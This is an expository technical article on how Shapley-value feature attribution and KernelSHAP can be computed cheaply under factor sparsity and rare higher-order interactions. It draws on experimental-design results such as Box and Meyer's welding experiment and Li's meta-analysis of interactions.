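# Factor sparsity and rare higher-order interactions as assumptions for cheap attribution of model predictions

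## Attributing a prediction by switching features on and off

Feature attribution explains a single prediction of a trained model by giving each feature of the input a number that represents its contribution to the output. A feature can be any part of the input that a user can keep or replace, such as a table column, a word, a sentence or an image patch. For example, a lender might ask how much an applicant's income and the length of the loan each raised the predicted risk of default.

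Many attribution methods need no access to the model's internals. They rerun the model on altered copies of the input, in which some features keep their values and the others take substitute values, and estimate each feature's contribution from the outputs. Statisticians have long faced the same problem in designing experiments, where the features are called factors and might be fertilisers or machine settings. With two settings each, p features have 2^p combinations, so every practical method runs a small part of them and assumes something about the rest. *Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (Herren, Hahn and Alcantara, 2026) points to two assumptions that attribution can borrow from experimental design: factor sparsity, under which only a few features matter, and the rarity of interactions among many features.

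### The value function

Switching a feature off means replacing its value with a baseline value. Herren and colleagues describe the procedure as a switch between two complete inputs, the target (t₁, …, tₚ), whose prediction needs explaining, and the baseline (b₁, …, bₚ). For any set S of features, the user builds a hybrid input that takes the values of the features in S from the target and the rest from the baseline. The value function v(S) is the model's output on this hybrid, so v(all) is the prediction itself and v(none) is the output on the baseline. The attributions divide up the difference between these two outputs.

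*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model scores the sentiment of the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress". The six words are the features, and a word is switched off by replacing it with a neutral placeholder. Replacing "never" leaves a sentence about acting that fails to impress, and the score turns from positive to negative. When a model writes text instead of giving a score, *SPEX* measures how probable the model's original answer remains after the change, so v(S) is still a single number.

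Users can choose from many baselines. Common choices in the survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, include a row of zeros, the average of the data, a draw from the training set and, for pictures, a blurred copy. A user can also average the output over many baseline rows, or only over data that match the target on the kept features. These two averages agree when the features are statistically independent and generally differ otherwise. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and the choice of baseline is one that unlimited computing time would not remove. The baseline also affects how strongly features interact. The counts of model runs below are for a single baseline row; averaging over n rows multiplies them by n.

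With three features there are eight hybrid inputs:

| Features kept | Code | Input to the model |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | (b₁, b₂, b₃) |
| 1 | (1, 0, 0) | (t₁, b₂, b₃) |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0) | (b₁, t₂, b₃) |
| 3 | (0, 0, 1) | (b₁, b₂, t₃) |
| 1, 2 | (1, 1, 0) | (t₁, t₂, b₃) |
| 1, 3 | (1, 0, 1) | (t₁, b₂, t₃) |
| 2, 3 | (0, 1, 1) | (b₁, t₂, t₃) |
| 1, 2, 3 | (1, 1, 1) | (t₁, t₂, t₃) |

The codes are the coordinates of the corners of a cube, and moving along an edge switches one feature and leaves the other two unchanged. Four edges run in each direction, so the cube gives four measurements of the effect of switching on feature 1, one for each on/off combination of features 2 and 3.

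Compute is measured in evaluations, where one evaluation is one run of the model at one corner. Six features have 64 corners, which are easy to evaluate. Twenty features have 1,048,576, and a model that handles a hundred inputs a second would need almost three hours to explain one prediction. A hundred features, such as the words in a short paragraph, have about 1.27 × 10³⁰ corners, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion evaluations a second.

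### Main effects and interactions

If the output changes by the same amount along all four edges in the direction of feature 1, the feature acts alone. If the changes differ, the feature interacts with others, meaning its effect depends on which of them are present. A feature's main effect is the part of the output it contributes by itself. An interaction of order k is a part that k features contribute jointly and that cannot be split into contributions from smaller groups.

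The game theorist John Harsanyi gave this idea an exact form in 1959, for the gains that groups of players make by cooperating. His term for the joint part was the dividend. Dehez (2015), in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*, writes out the first few, taking v(none) to be zero:

d(1) = v(1)

d(1,2) = v(1,2) − v(1) − v(2)

d(1,2,3) = v(1,2,3) − v(1,2) − v(1,3) − v(2,3) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3)

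Each dividend is what remains of a set's value after subtracting the dividends of all the smaller sets inside it. Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, puts it as the part that a set creates jointly and none of its proper subsets creates. Adding the pieces up again gives back the value function:

v(S) = v(none) + the sum of d(T) over all non-empty sets T contained in S

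A dividend thus contributes to v only when the user keeps all of its features. Every value function has exactly one such expansion. Including v(none), it has 2^p coefficients, the same as the number of possible evaluations of v, so rewriting v in this form saves nothing unless many coefficients are close to zero.

Take a model with six features, and let xᵢ be 1 when the user keeps feature i and 0 otherwise. Suppose that

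v = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂

Feature 1 alone gives 2, feature 2 alone gives 1, and the two together give 4, which is 1 more than their sum. The extra 1 is an interaction of order two. Only three of the 64 coefficients are non-zero, and features 3 to 6 have no effect.

The same function has a second expansion, common in signal processing and in the analysis of experiments. Code a kept feature as z = +1 and a replaced one as z = −1, and substitute x = (1 + z)/2. The running example becomes

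v = 1.75 + 1.25z₁ + 0.75z₂ + 0.25z₁z₂

These are the Fourier coefficients. The constant 1.75 is the average of v over all 64 sets. Doubling the coefficient of z₁ gives 2.5, the average change from switching on feature 1 over every state of the others, which is what an experimenter normally means by a main effect. The dividend d(1) = 2 measures the change from the baseline alone. The numbers differ because the product x₁x₂ equals (1 + z₁ + z₂ + z₁z₂)/4, so that a dividend of order two also feeds the Fourier coefficients of order one. (Kang and colleagues code a kept feature as −1, which reverses the sign of every coefficient of odd order.)

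The two expansions always involve the same features and have the same highest order of interaction. They can differ sharply in the number of non-zero coefficients, since one dividend of order k spreads over 2^k Fourier coefficients. Dividends are also more sensitive to noise, because calculating one of order k means adding and subtracting 2^k outputs, and small errors in those outputs can accumulate. Kang and colleagues therefore work with Fourier coefficients, where small disturbances in v remain small.

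### The Shapley value

An attribution has to compress all of these coefficients into one number per feature. The most widely used rule is the Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a cooperative game. It starts from marginal contributions, the changes v(S with i) − v(S) along the edges of the cube, and takes a weighted average of them:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (p − |S| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ], summed over all sets S that leave out i

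Here |S| is the number of features in S. With three features, the four edges have weights 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3. The weights come from switching the features on one at a time in random order, starting from the baseline. Over all p! orders, the output changes by φᵢ on average when feature i comes on.

In the running example, switching on feature 1 adds 2 if feature 2 is still off and 3 if it is already on. Each case covers half of the orders, so φ₁ = 2.5. The same reasoning gives φ₂ = 1.5. The other four features never change the output, so they get zero. Shapley values always sum to v(all) − v(none), which is 4 here. Behnam notes that the Shapley value is the only attribution that has this property, treats interchangeable features alike, gives zero to any feature that never changes the output, and, when one game is the sum of two others, equals the sum of their attributions.

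Dividends make the calculation shorter. A marginal contribution of feature i is the sum of all dividends that contain i and otherwise involve only features already on, an identity that *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (2025) sets out. In a random order, each dividend enters the output at the moment when the last of its features comes on, and every one of its features is equally likely to be last. The Shapley value therefore divides each dividend equally among the features in it. For three features,

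φ₁ = d(1) + ½ [d(1,2) + d(1,3)] + ⅓ d(1,2,3)

A feature gets its whole main effect, plus half of every pair term and a third of every triple term that include it. An interaction among ten features would give each of them a tenth of its dividend.

Adding a third-order term to the running example gives v = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃. The new term raises the attributions of features 1, 2 and 3 by one unit each.

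| Feature | v = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | with 3x₁x₂x₃ added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 + ½ = 2.5 | 2 + ½ + 1 = 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 + ½ = 1.5 | 1 + ½ + 1 = 2.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, 5, 6 | 0 each | 0 each |
| Sum | 4 | 7 |

Feature 3 now has an attribution of 1, although switching it on changes nothing unless features 1 and 2 are already on. This dependence can't be seen from the attributions alone. The film review has the same problem. According to Kang and colleagues, methods that give one number per word assign positive sentiment to "never" and "fails" separately, even though the effect comes from the two words together.

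The Fourier coefficients also yield the Shapley value, by a rule that Kang and colleagues derive. With kept features coded as +1, φᵢ is twice the sum, over all odd-sized sets containing i, of each set's coefficient divided by the set's size. In the original example, this gives 2 × 1.25 = 2.5 for feature 1. The coefficient 0.25 of z₁z₂ is not used, because the 1.25 already accounts for feature 1's half-share of the pair.

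### KernelSHAP

Both forms of the Shapley value still involve all 2^p evaluations. A cheaper route runs through regression. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proposed the method now known as KernelSHAP, which approximates v by a function with no interactions in it:

u(S) = β₀ + the sum of βᵢ over the features i in S

The coefficients minimise the squared difference between u(S) and v(S), with a weight for each set that depends only on its size s:

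w(s) = (p − 1) / [ C(p, s) × s × (p − s) ]

C(p, s) is the number of sets of size s. For six features, the weight is 1/6 for a set that keeps one feature or replaces one, 1/24 for sizes two and four, and 1/36 for size three. The fit therefore depends most on sets where the user has replaced very few features or nearly all of them. For s = 0 and s = p the formula divides by zero, and Lundberg and Lee treat these weights as infinite. The fit must then be exact for these two sets, so β₀ = v(none) and the βᵢ sum to v(all) − v(none). Software imposes these constraints directly and fits the remaining sets by weighted least squares.

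If the regression covers all 2^p sets, the fitted βᵢ are exactly the Shapley values, however many interactions v contains. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) places this among a wider group of results in which different weights lead to different known attributions. Fitting the same regression to a sample of sets requires fewer evaluations of v. *PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) describes KernelSHAP as approximating v with a linear function fitted to the sampled evaluations, then reporting the Shapley values of that function, which are its coefficients. The constraint on the sum holds for any sample because the user always evaluates v(all) and v(none), so a correct total is not evidence that the individual attributions are correct.

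### Faithfulness

A separate check is whether an explanation predicts the model's output on sets other than the full one. The faithfulness of an explanation is the share of the variance in v over random feature sets that it reproduces:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations of v from its mean)

Both sums run over all 2^p sets, but in practice they are estimated from a random sample. Kang and colleagues use 10,000 sets for each input. A value of 1 means perfect reproduction, 0 means no better than always predicting the average, and a negative value means worse than that.

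Exact Shapley values can have low faithfulness. Used as an additive prediction, the values 2.5 and 1.5 in the first version of the running example have a faithfulness of 0.94, but the values 3.5, 2.5 and 1 in the second version reach only 0.43. A linear function chosen for faithfulness alone would reach 0.83 in the second version, and no explanation without interactions can account for the remaining variance. On film reviews of 8 to 15 words, Kang and colleagues measured an average faithfulness of 0.62 for KernelSHAP and 0.84 for a plain linear regression on uniformly drawn sets. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, the averages were −0.25 and 0.68. Some of the drop for longer reviews may be estimation error, since the sampled sets are then a tiny fraction of all possible sets. But much of the gap between the methods arises because Shapley values are designed to divide a total rather than to maximize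 faithfulness.

### What a small sample leaves open

Estimation error is harder to judge, because users rarely have the exact values to compare against. Suppose the extra term in the running example were 3x₄x₅x₆ instead of 3x₁x₂x₃. A user evaluates the model with no features kept, with each feature alone, with each pair and with all six, which takes 1 + 6 + 15 + 1 = 23 runs. The original and modified models give identical outputs on all 23 runs, but the Shapley values are 3.5, 2.5, 1, 0, 0, 0 for the original and 2.5, 1.5, 0, 1, 1, 1 for the modified model. The user therefore cannot tell from these outputs which set of values is right.

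Software will still return six numbers, even if the evaluations don't determine them. Behnam makes this point about a related problem, estimating how much each stored memory helps an AI agent from a log of which memories it retrieved. If every entry in the log contains the same number of memories, the log doesn't determine any of their Shapley values, however long it grows. Extra evaluations help only if they distinguish between value functions that fit the earlier ones equally well. With 2^p unknown coefficients, a few dozen evaluations will always leave more than one function that fits, so they can stand in for all 2^p only if the user can assume enough about v to rule out most functions beforehand.

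## Factor sparsity and rare interactions: what each assumption says and where it came from

Both assumptions come from industrial screening experiments, in which engineers vary many factors at once to find the few that affect a product's quality. Every run takes material and time, so they can try only a small fraction of the possible combinations. *Recent Research in Experimental Design for Quality Improvement with Applications to Logistics* (Box, 1984) links the growing attention to such experiments with Japanese manufacturing quality. American factories had 63.5 assembly-line defects per 100 air conditioners, compared with 0.95 in Japan, where engineers made much use of experiments with many factors and few runs. George Box, a statistician at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and R. Daniel Meyer set out the conditions under which so few runs can be enough.

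### The welding experiment

Box and Meyer (1985), in *Some New Ideas in the Analysis of Screening Designs*, took their main example from the National Railway Corporation of Japan. The railway's engineers studied nine factors that might affect weld strength: the kind of welding rod (A), drying period (B), welded material (C), thickness (D), angle (E), opening (F), current (G), welding method (H) and preheating (J). Each factor had two settings, minus and plus, which gives 512 combinations. They ran 16 of these and measured the tensile strength of each weld in kilograms per square millimetre.

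The sixteen measurements give sixteen independent numbers, the overall average of 43.0 and fifteen effects. Each effect is the average strength over eight of the runs minus the average over the other eight. Nine of the effects measured the nine factors, four measured interactions between two factors that the engineers thought likely, and two measured only experimental error. The welded material had an effect of 3.10 and the drying period 2.15. The other thirteen effects were all between -0.43 and 0.43.

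To judge whether the two large effects could be chance, Box and Meyer (1984), in *Analyzing Two-Level Fractional Factorial Experiments for Possible Dispersion Effects*, plotted all fifteen on normal probability paper, where values that reflect only noise fall close to a straight line. Thirteen did so, and material and drying period lay well off the line. If these two factors are the only ones that matter, the 16 runs amount to four repeats of each of their four combinations:

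| Drying period | Material | Measured strengths | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | 40.2, 40.2, 40.6, 40.6 | 40.4 |
| + | − | 42.4, 42.4, 42.4, 42.5 | 42.4 |
| − | + | 42.2, 43.6, 43.7, 44.0 | 43.4 |
| + | + | 44.7, 45.5, 45.9, 46.5 | 45.7 |

Changing the drying period adds 2.0 with one material and 2.3 with the other, so the two factors barely interact. The strengths also vary much more within the lower two rows than within the upper two. Box and Meyer took this as a sign that the material affects the consistency of the weld as well as its average strength. They also considered whether the variation came from another factor that matters only with the second material, but the eight runs with that material did not support this explanation. They treated these findings as leads for further experiments, not final conclusions.

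The interpretation of one of the small effects depends on what the analyst assumes. In these 16 runs, thickness is at its plus setting exactly when drying period and material are both plus or both minus. The effect of 0.13 listed for thickness could therefore equally be the interaction between drying period and material. Statisticians call two effects aliased when a design cannot separate them. An analyst who rules out that interaction will attribute the 0.13 to thickness, while one who believes that only drying period and material are active will attribute it to the interaction.

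### Guessing the interactions or limiting the factors

Box and Meyer describe two ways to justify an experiment this small. Both assume effect sparsity, meaning that only a small proportion of main effects and interactions are active. Box and Meyer compare this assumption to the Pareto diagram, a chart that factories use to identify the few causes behind most of their defects.

The railway's engineers used the older justification, which relies on knowledge of the process to pick the likely interactions. Nine factors form 36 pairs. The engineers allowed for interactions in four pairs and assumed that the other 32 were negligible, along with every interaction of three or more factors. The four interactions ranged from −0.03 to 0.43, about the same size as the two effects that measured only error (0.30 and 0.13). Box and Meyer object that picking likely interactions is often difficult or impossible.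 If an engineer needs an experiment to find out which single factors matter, it is illogical to expect the same engineer to know beforehand which pairs matter.

Factor sparsity assumes that only a small subset of the factors is active. The analyst knows roughly how large the subset is but not which factors are in it. Factors in the subset can have main effects and interactions of any order, while the rest have no effect. The welding design suits a subset of two because it runs each of the 36 pairs of factors at all four combinations of settings, four times each. The analyst can therefore identify the active pair from the results, without having to guess beforehand. Larger subsets need designs that cover every group of three or four factors in the same way.

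Box and Meyer also estimated how sparse effects are in practice. In the fractional experiments printed in three textbooks, 15% to 45% of the effects appeared to be active. The spread of the active effects was 5 to 15 times that of the inert ones.

### Four regularities with similar names

Effect sparsity limits the number of active effects, and factor sparsity limits the number of active factors. Experimenters also rely on effect hierarchy and effect heredity. Hierarchy means that main effects tend to be larger than two-factor interactions, which tend to be larger than three-factor interactions, and so on. Heredity means that interactions tend to occur among factors that also have main effects. The factors in an interaction are called its parents, and the usual minimum requirement is that at least one parent is active, as Weese, Ockuly and colleagues define it in *A Meta Analysis of Response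 Surface Designs*.

Heredity helps when a design leaves several interactions aliased. Another of Box and Meyer's examples is an injection-moulding experiment with eight factors in 16 runs. Two of its three large effects belonged to holding pressure (5.5) and booster pressure (−3.8). The third, 4.6, was the sum of four interactions that the design could not separate:

- mould temperature with booster pressure
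- moisture content with cycle time
- holding pressure with screw speed
- cavity thickness with gate size

Only the first and third of these include one of the two pressures, so heredity makes them more likely. Screw speed also had the next largest main effect, 1.2, which favours its interaction with holding pressure, but confirming this would take more runs.

The names are easy to confuse. Writers often use "sparsity of effects" to mean effect hierarchy, the claim that main effects and two-factor interactions dominate. In *System Regularities in Design of Experiments and Their Application*, Li (2006) calls the same regularity "effect sparsity" for most of a chapter and "factor sparsity" in the chapter's summary. Herren and colleagues use "effect sparsity" with a measure that counts active factors.

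One of Li's examples, an experiment on a wet clutch, satisfies effect sparsity reasonably well but not factor sparsity. Engineers measured the drag torque for all 128 combinations of seven factors. Of the 127 effects, only 21 were active: five main effects, nine two-factor interactions and seven three-factor interactions. But at least six of the seven factors were active. Five had active main effects. The sixth, labelled D, had a main effect of only 0.07 foot-pounds but was in five of the nine active pairs, including one with an effect of −0.91. Heredity holds in its weaker form, since four of the nine pairs have two active parents and the other five have one.

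### Why neither assumption implies the other

If a model's output depends only on an interaction among five of its 1,000 features, the model satisfies factor sparsity because the other 995 have no effect. But an analyst who allows only for main effects and pairwise interactions will miss the five-way interaction. A model that adds up 1,000 main effects of equal size has no interactions, but it does not satisfy factor sparsity because no small group of features accounts for its output. A language model could plausibly behave in either way. An answer might depend on five sentences of a document that are useful only together, while a score for the tone of a text might rise or fall a little with every word.

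Herren and colleagues give two measures that match the two assumptions. Both come from sensitivity analysis, the study of how a simulation's inputs affect its output. Let σ² be the variance of the output over random inputs, and let σ²(u) be the part due to the main effect or interaction of the features in u. When the inputs are drawn uniformly from the corners of the on/off cube, σ²(u) is the square of the corresponding Fourier coefficient. The user chooses a small tolerance ε, such as 0.05.

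The truncation dimension is the smallest number d for which

Σ σ²(u), over all non-empty sets u drawn from features 1 to d, is at least (1 − ε)σ²

The user numbers the features in order of importance. The truncation dimension is then roughly the number of features needed, along with all interactions among them, to account for 95% of the variance.

The superposition dimension is the smallest number d for which

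Σ σ²(u), over all sets u of between 1 and d features, is at least (1 − ε)σ²

It is the highest order of interaction needed to account for 95% of the variance, whichever features are involved. The table gives both dimensions for several value functions, with ε = 0.05 and the codes from the previous section, where x is 1 or 0 and z is +1 or −1.

| Value function | Features | Truncation dimension | Superposition dimension |
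|---|---|---|---|
| 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ + 3x₁x₂x₃ | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| z₁z₂z₃z₄z₅ | 1,000 | 5 | 5 |
| z₁ + z₂ + … + z₁₀₀₀ | 1,000 | 950 | 1 |
| 200 separate products of five z's each | 1,000 | 950 | 5 |

The first function contains an interaction, but its superposition dimension is 1 because the interaction accounts for only 2.9% of the variance. With ε = 0.01, the dimension would be 2. The last function has many active features and high-order interactions, so assuming factor sparsity or a limit on order would not help. It does satisfy effect sparsity, since only 200 of its 2^1000 Fourier coefficients are nonzero.

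Both dimensions measure variance over random inputs, so a term that contributes little to the variance can still make up much of a single prediction. Take v = x₁ + x₂x₃⋯x₁₁. A random set keeps all ten features in the product with probability 1/1,024, so the product accounts for about 0.4% of the variance. Both dimensions equal 1 even with ε = 0.01, and the ten features appear to have no effect. With all features kept, however, the product supplies half of the total of 2, and each of the ten has a Shapley value of 0.1. Low dimensions therefore show that a simple explanation will predict the output well on most feature sets, but they do not guarantee that the Shapley values calculated from it are correct.

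### How often interactions are active in experiments

Li measured these regularities in published data from 46 experiments with 113 measured responses. In each experiment, the engineers had run every combination of at least three two-level factors (a full factorial design), so Li could calculate every interaction without aliasing. The work also appeared in the journal *Complexity* in 2006, with Nandan Sudarsanam and Daniel Frey as co-authors.

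To separate active from inert effects, Li used a method by the statistician Russell Lenth, which estimates the noise level from the median size of the effects and counts an effect as active if it clearly exceeds that level. The method depends on most effects being inert. If many were active, the median would rise and some active effects would fall below the threshold. The last column below applies Li's percentages to a system with 12 factors.

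| Order of effect | Effects examined | Active | Share active (95% interval) | Expected active among 12 factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main effects | 410 | 170 | 41% (37–46%) | 5 of 12 |
| Two factors | 569 | 63 | 11% (9–14%) | 7 of 66 |
| Three factors | 383 | 26 | 6.8% (4.5–9.8%) | 15 of 220 |
| Four factors | 141 | 4 | 2.8% (0.8–7.1%) | 14 of 495 |

The share of active effects falls with each increase in order, as effect hierarchy predicts. Effect sizes also fall. The median main effect was about four times the median two-factor interaction, which was more than twice the median three-factor interaction. There were many exceptions, including a number of two- and three-factor interactions larger than the median main effect.

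Heredity was even stronger. A two-factor interaction was active in 33% of cases when both factors had active main effects, 4.5% when one did and 0.48% when neither did. For three-factor interactions, the share was 15% with three active factors, 6.7% with two, 3.5% with one and 1.2% with none. An interaction between two active factors was almost as likely to be active as a single factor's main effect.

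Weese and colleagues later examined 263 responses from 134 papers published between 1990 and 2014. These experiments used designs for fitting curved surfaces, mostly with three to five factors. Effects were active more often than in Li's data, at 58% for main effects and 21% for two-factor interactions, or 52% and 16% after correcting for the number of tests. Both parents were active for 65% of the active interactions, one parent for 30% and neither for 5%. Hierarchy and heredity run in the same direction in both studies, but the percentages depend on the kind of experiment and the test for activity. Weese and colleagues did not study interactions among three or more factors, so the figures for those come only from Li's data.

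### Rare does not mean few

The last column of the table shows why ignoring higher-order interactions can be risky. Each three-factor interaction is less likely to be active than each two-factor interaction, but there are far more of them. With 12 factors, Li's rates imply about 22 active two- and three-factor interactions, about two-thirds of which involve three factors. Li concludes that three-factor interactions become critically important in systems with many factors.

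The problem grows with the number of features. With p features, there are (p − 2)/3 times as many triples as pairs, or 3.3 times as many for 12 features and 33 times for 100. Active triples are fewer than active pairs only if the share of effects that are active falls by more than this factor from pairs to triples. In Li's data, that share fell by a factor of 1.6.

Heredity lowers the number of active interactions, but active triples still outnumber active pairs. If five of the 12 factors have active main effects, Li's conditional rates give about 5 active pairs and 10 active triples. Nearly nine of those ten triples would include at least one factor without an active main effect.

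Effect sparsity has a similar weakness when it is stated as a proportion. In Li's data, 17% of all effects up to order four were active, close to the lower end of Box and Meyer's range. Fifteen percent of all possible effects is 77 effects with nine factors and about 157,000 with 20 features. An attribution method takes little compute only if the number of active effects stays small as the number of features grows.

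### Why hierarchy is common in experiments

Li and colleagues give reasons for hierarchy that concern how engineers experiment more than how the world works. Engineers often change each factor only slightly, because they are trying to improve a process that already works. If the response is smooth, halving the range of every factor cuts main effects to about half, two-factor interactions to about a quarter and three-factor interactions to about an eighth. Engineers also choose variables that make the system's behaviour simple to describe.

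These reasons apply less well to attribution. Replacing a word with a placeholder or a column with zero can be a large change, and the user usually takes the words, columns or image patches as given. A baseline close to the target would make interactions smaller but also change what the attribution measures.

Prior screening has the opposite effect, because a team usually runs a full factorial experiment only after a smaller one has removed the factors that seem inert. Li therefore warns that the published percentages may be too high for systems in general. A user who explains a prediction from hundreds of unscreened features might find a smaller share of active effects than Li did. The published experiments therefore give no reliable percentages for trained models, which need their own measurements.

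The number of active interactions also depends on the scale of the output. When two factors multiply each other's effects, taking the logarithm of the response turns the product into a sum and removes the interaction. But when Li took the logarithm of the clutch's drag torque, the same five main effects remained active and the number of active two-factor interactions rose from nine to twelve. Users of attribution methods make a similar choice between explaining a classifier's probability and its log-odds, and the clutch example shows that a logarithmic scale does not always reduce the number of interactions.

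### Applying the assumptions to SHAP

Herren and colleagues applied both assumptions to SHAP, the family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, in a paper first posted in 2022 and since revised. Their starting point is close to Box and Meyer's objection. Scientific knowledge may rule out particular interactions in a traditional experiment, but users of a high-dimensional model will often find it difficult to name the interactions that can be left out. They suggest that users instead choose which feature sets to evaluate according to a general hypothesis, such as factor sparsity or the rarity of higher-order interactions.

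The choice of assumption affects which effects a method examines first. Herren and colleagues draw on two search procedures by the statistician Giles Hooker. The breadth-first version examines all main effects, then all pairs, then all triples, and stops when the effects found so far account for enough of the variance. It is efficient if most higher-order interactions have little effect. The depth-first version assumes factor sparsity, so it can examine the higher-order interactions of a few features without covering every pair. Either search can take a lot of computation if its assumption is wrong.

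They also point out that an industrial experiment or physical simulation usually has a manageable number of factors but may be slow or expensive to run, whereas a trained model usually returns a prediction quickly but may have hundreds or thousands of features. Some tools from experimental design are therefore not always practical for attribution, including Gaussian process surrogates, which are statistical models that stand in for a slow simulation. The contrast is weaker for large language models, since a single run on a long document can take seconds.

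The railway's engineers tested about 3% of their possible combinations, while a user with 100 features who can run 10,000 evaluations tests fewer than one in 10²⁶ of theirs. The larger number of evaluations still helps, because it allows designs that cover many more small groups of features than an industrial experiment could.

The welding experiment also had noise, so an effect of 0.13 could be measurement error, and "inert" meant that the effect did not stand out from the noise. A deterministic model has no measurement error, so if switching supposedly inert features changes the output, those features have some effect, however small. The user then has to decide how large an effect must be to count as active, based on how accurate the attributions need to be.

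## Few evaluations when interactions involve at most two features

If no interaction involves more than two features, a user can calculate every Shapley value exactly from about 2p evaluations, however many features are active. The Shapley value splits each pair's dividend equally between the two features, so the user needs only the sum of a feature's pair dividends, not each one separately.

### No interactions

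The simplest case is a value function with main effects only. Switching on feature i then changes the output by the same amount whatever the state of the other features, and there is nothing to share:

φᵢ = d(i) = v(i) − v(none)

The user evaluates the baseline and then each feature alone, which takes p + 1 evaluations. Herren and colleagues count 2p for the same calculation, two for each feature, but the baseline value v(none) is the same in every difference and needs only one evaluation.

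Removing each feature from the full input would work just as well, with φᵢ = v(all) − v(all but i). People often probe models this way, by deleting one word or blanking one column at a time. When features interact, the two shortcuts can disagree. In the running example, v = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, adding each feature alone to the baseline gives attributions of 2 and 1, while removing each from the full input gives 3 and 2. The attributions should sum to 4, but adding gives 3 because it leaves out the interaction, and removing gives 5 because it counts the interaction twice.

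### First in and last in

Averaging the two shortcuts corrects both errors. With main effects and pair terms only,

v(i) − v(none) = d(i)

v(all) − v(all but i) = d(i) + Σ d(i,j), summed over all other features j

The first line is the change when feature i comes on before all the others, and the second is the change when it comes on after them. Their average contains the whole main effect and half of every pair term that includes i, which is the Shapley value:

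φᵢ = ½ [v(i) − v(none)] + ½ [v(all) − v(all but i)]

The calculation uses the sets that keep no features, one feature, all but one and all of them, or 2p + 2 evaluations. For the running example that is 14 of the 64 sets:

| Feature | First in | Last in | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 4 − 1 = 3 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 1 − 0 = 1 | 4 − 2 = 2 | 1.5 |
| 3, 4, 5, 6 | 0 each | 0 each | 0 each |
| Sum | 3 | 5 | 4 |

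The averages match the exact values from the first section. A user who cares about a single feature, such as the applicant's income, needs only four evaluations, however many other features there are.

These evaluations do not show which features interact. Suppose one model has pair terms of size 1 for features 1 and 2 and for features 3 and 4, while an otherwise identical model has them for features 1 and 3 and for features 2 and 4. The models give the same output on all 2p + 2 sets and have the same Shapley values, since each of the four features has one partner in both models. A user who wants to know which features interact has to estimate up to p(p − 1)/2 terms, which is a much larger task.

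### Any set and its complement

The sets need not be at the extremes. Hu and Wang (2023), in *Computing SHAP Efficiently Using Model Structure Information*, proved a more general rule for models with interactions up to order two. Take any set S that leaves out feature i, and let T contain all the remaining features except i. Then

φᵢ = ½ [v(S with i) − v(S)] + ½ [v(T with i) − v(T)]

When the features in S are on, switching on i adds its main effect and its pair terms with S. The same holds for T. Every other feature belongs to exactly one of S and T, so the sum of the two changes counts each pair term once. For feature 1 in the running example, S = {3, 5} gives a change of 2 and T = {2, 4, 6} gives a change of 3, so the average is again 2.5.

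A user can cover all features by switching them on one at a time in any order, and then again in the reverse order. The features that come before i in one order come after it in the other, so the two changes for feature i are those in Hu and Wang's rule. The Python library SHAP includes a method of this kind, and its documentation lists 2(p + 1) evaluations per cycle. Only 2p of these are distinct, because both passes evaluate v(none) and v(all). The documentation for *permshap*, a function in the R package kernelshap, gives the figure as 2p.

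Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) found no published proof of the claim in SHAP's manual that one such cycle is exact, so they gave one in *Shapley Values*. The result also follows from Hu and Wang's earlier rule when S is the set of features that come before i.

Pairing an order with its reverse reduces error more than adding independent random orders. In the running example, a random order gives feature 1 a change of 2 or 3 with equal probability. The average over 25 independent random orders has a standard error of 0.1, while the average over one order and its reverse is exact. In Hu and Wang's simulation with ten features and four pair terms, a standard sampling method with 25 samples also left some attributions far from their true values, although 22 evaluations would have been enough for exact attributions.

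### Which value functions qualify

Some models satisfy the assumption by construction. Hu and Wang note the popularity of models that sum main effects and two-way interactions, which predict well and are easy to interpret. A sum of decision trees also qualifies if each tree is at most two splits deep, because each path then involves at most two features. In a classifier of this kind, the trees usually sum to the log-odds. The guarantee then covers attributions of the log-odds but not of the probability, because converting log-odds to a probability can create interactions of any order.

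If a model has no interactions above order two, whether v has any depends on the baseline. It has none when the user replaces features with a single baseline row, or averages over many rows drawn without regard to the kept features. Hu and Wang note that their conditions fail when the user averages only over data that match the target on the kept features. Suppose a model outputs feature 1, and in the data feature 1 equals 1 exactly when an odd number of features 2, 3 and 4 equal 1, with those three set by independent coin flips. Knowing two of the three gives no information about feature 1, but knowing all three determines it. With this averaging, v therefore has an interaction of order three, although the model uses only one feature.

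### The first sets in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP's standard implementation favours the same sets. According to Herren and colleagues, it starts with sets of size 1 and p − 1, then takes sizes 2 and p − 2, and continues towards the middle. At each step it includes all sets of the two sizes if the budget allows, and otherwise draws a random sample. With 100 features, the 200 sets of size 1 and 99 have about 19.5% of the total regression weight, so the software includes all of them only if the budget is at least about 1,025 evaluations.

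Herren and colleagues examined a regression for six features that uses the 12 sets that keep one feature or five. The constraint on the sum of the attributions also uses v(none) and v(all), which brings the total to 14 evaluations. They calculated the alias matrix, which lists how much of each interaction the regression mixes into each attribution. For the pair terms they show, half of each term goes to each of its two features and nothing goes to the others. A regression on all 62 sets other than the empty and full sets gives the same pattern. This mixing is correct for Shapley values, which are supposed to contain half of each pair term, but it would be a defect in an industrial experiment, where the engineer wants main effects free of interactions.

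The regression on these outermost sets has a simple solution for any number of features. Let aᵢ be the average of the first-in and last-in changes for feature i. Then

βᵢ = aᵢ + [v(all) − v(none) − Σ aⱼ] / p

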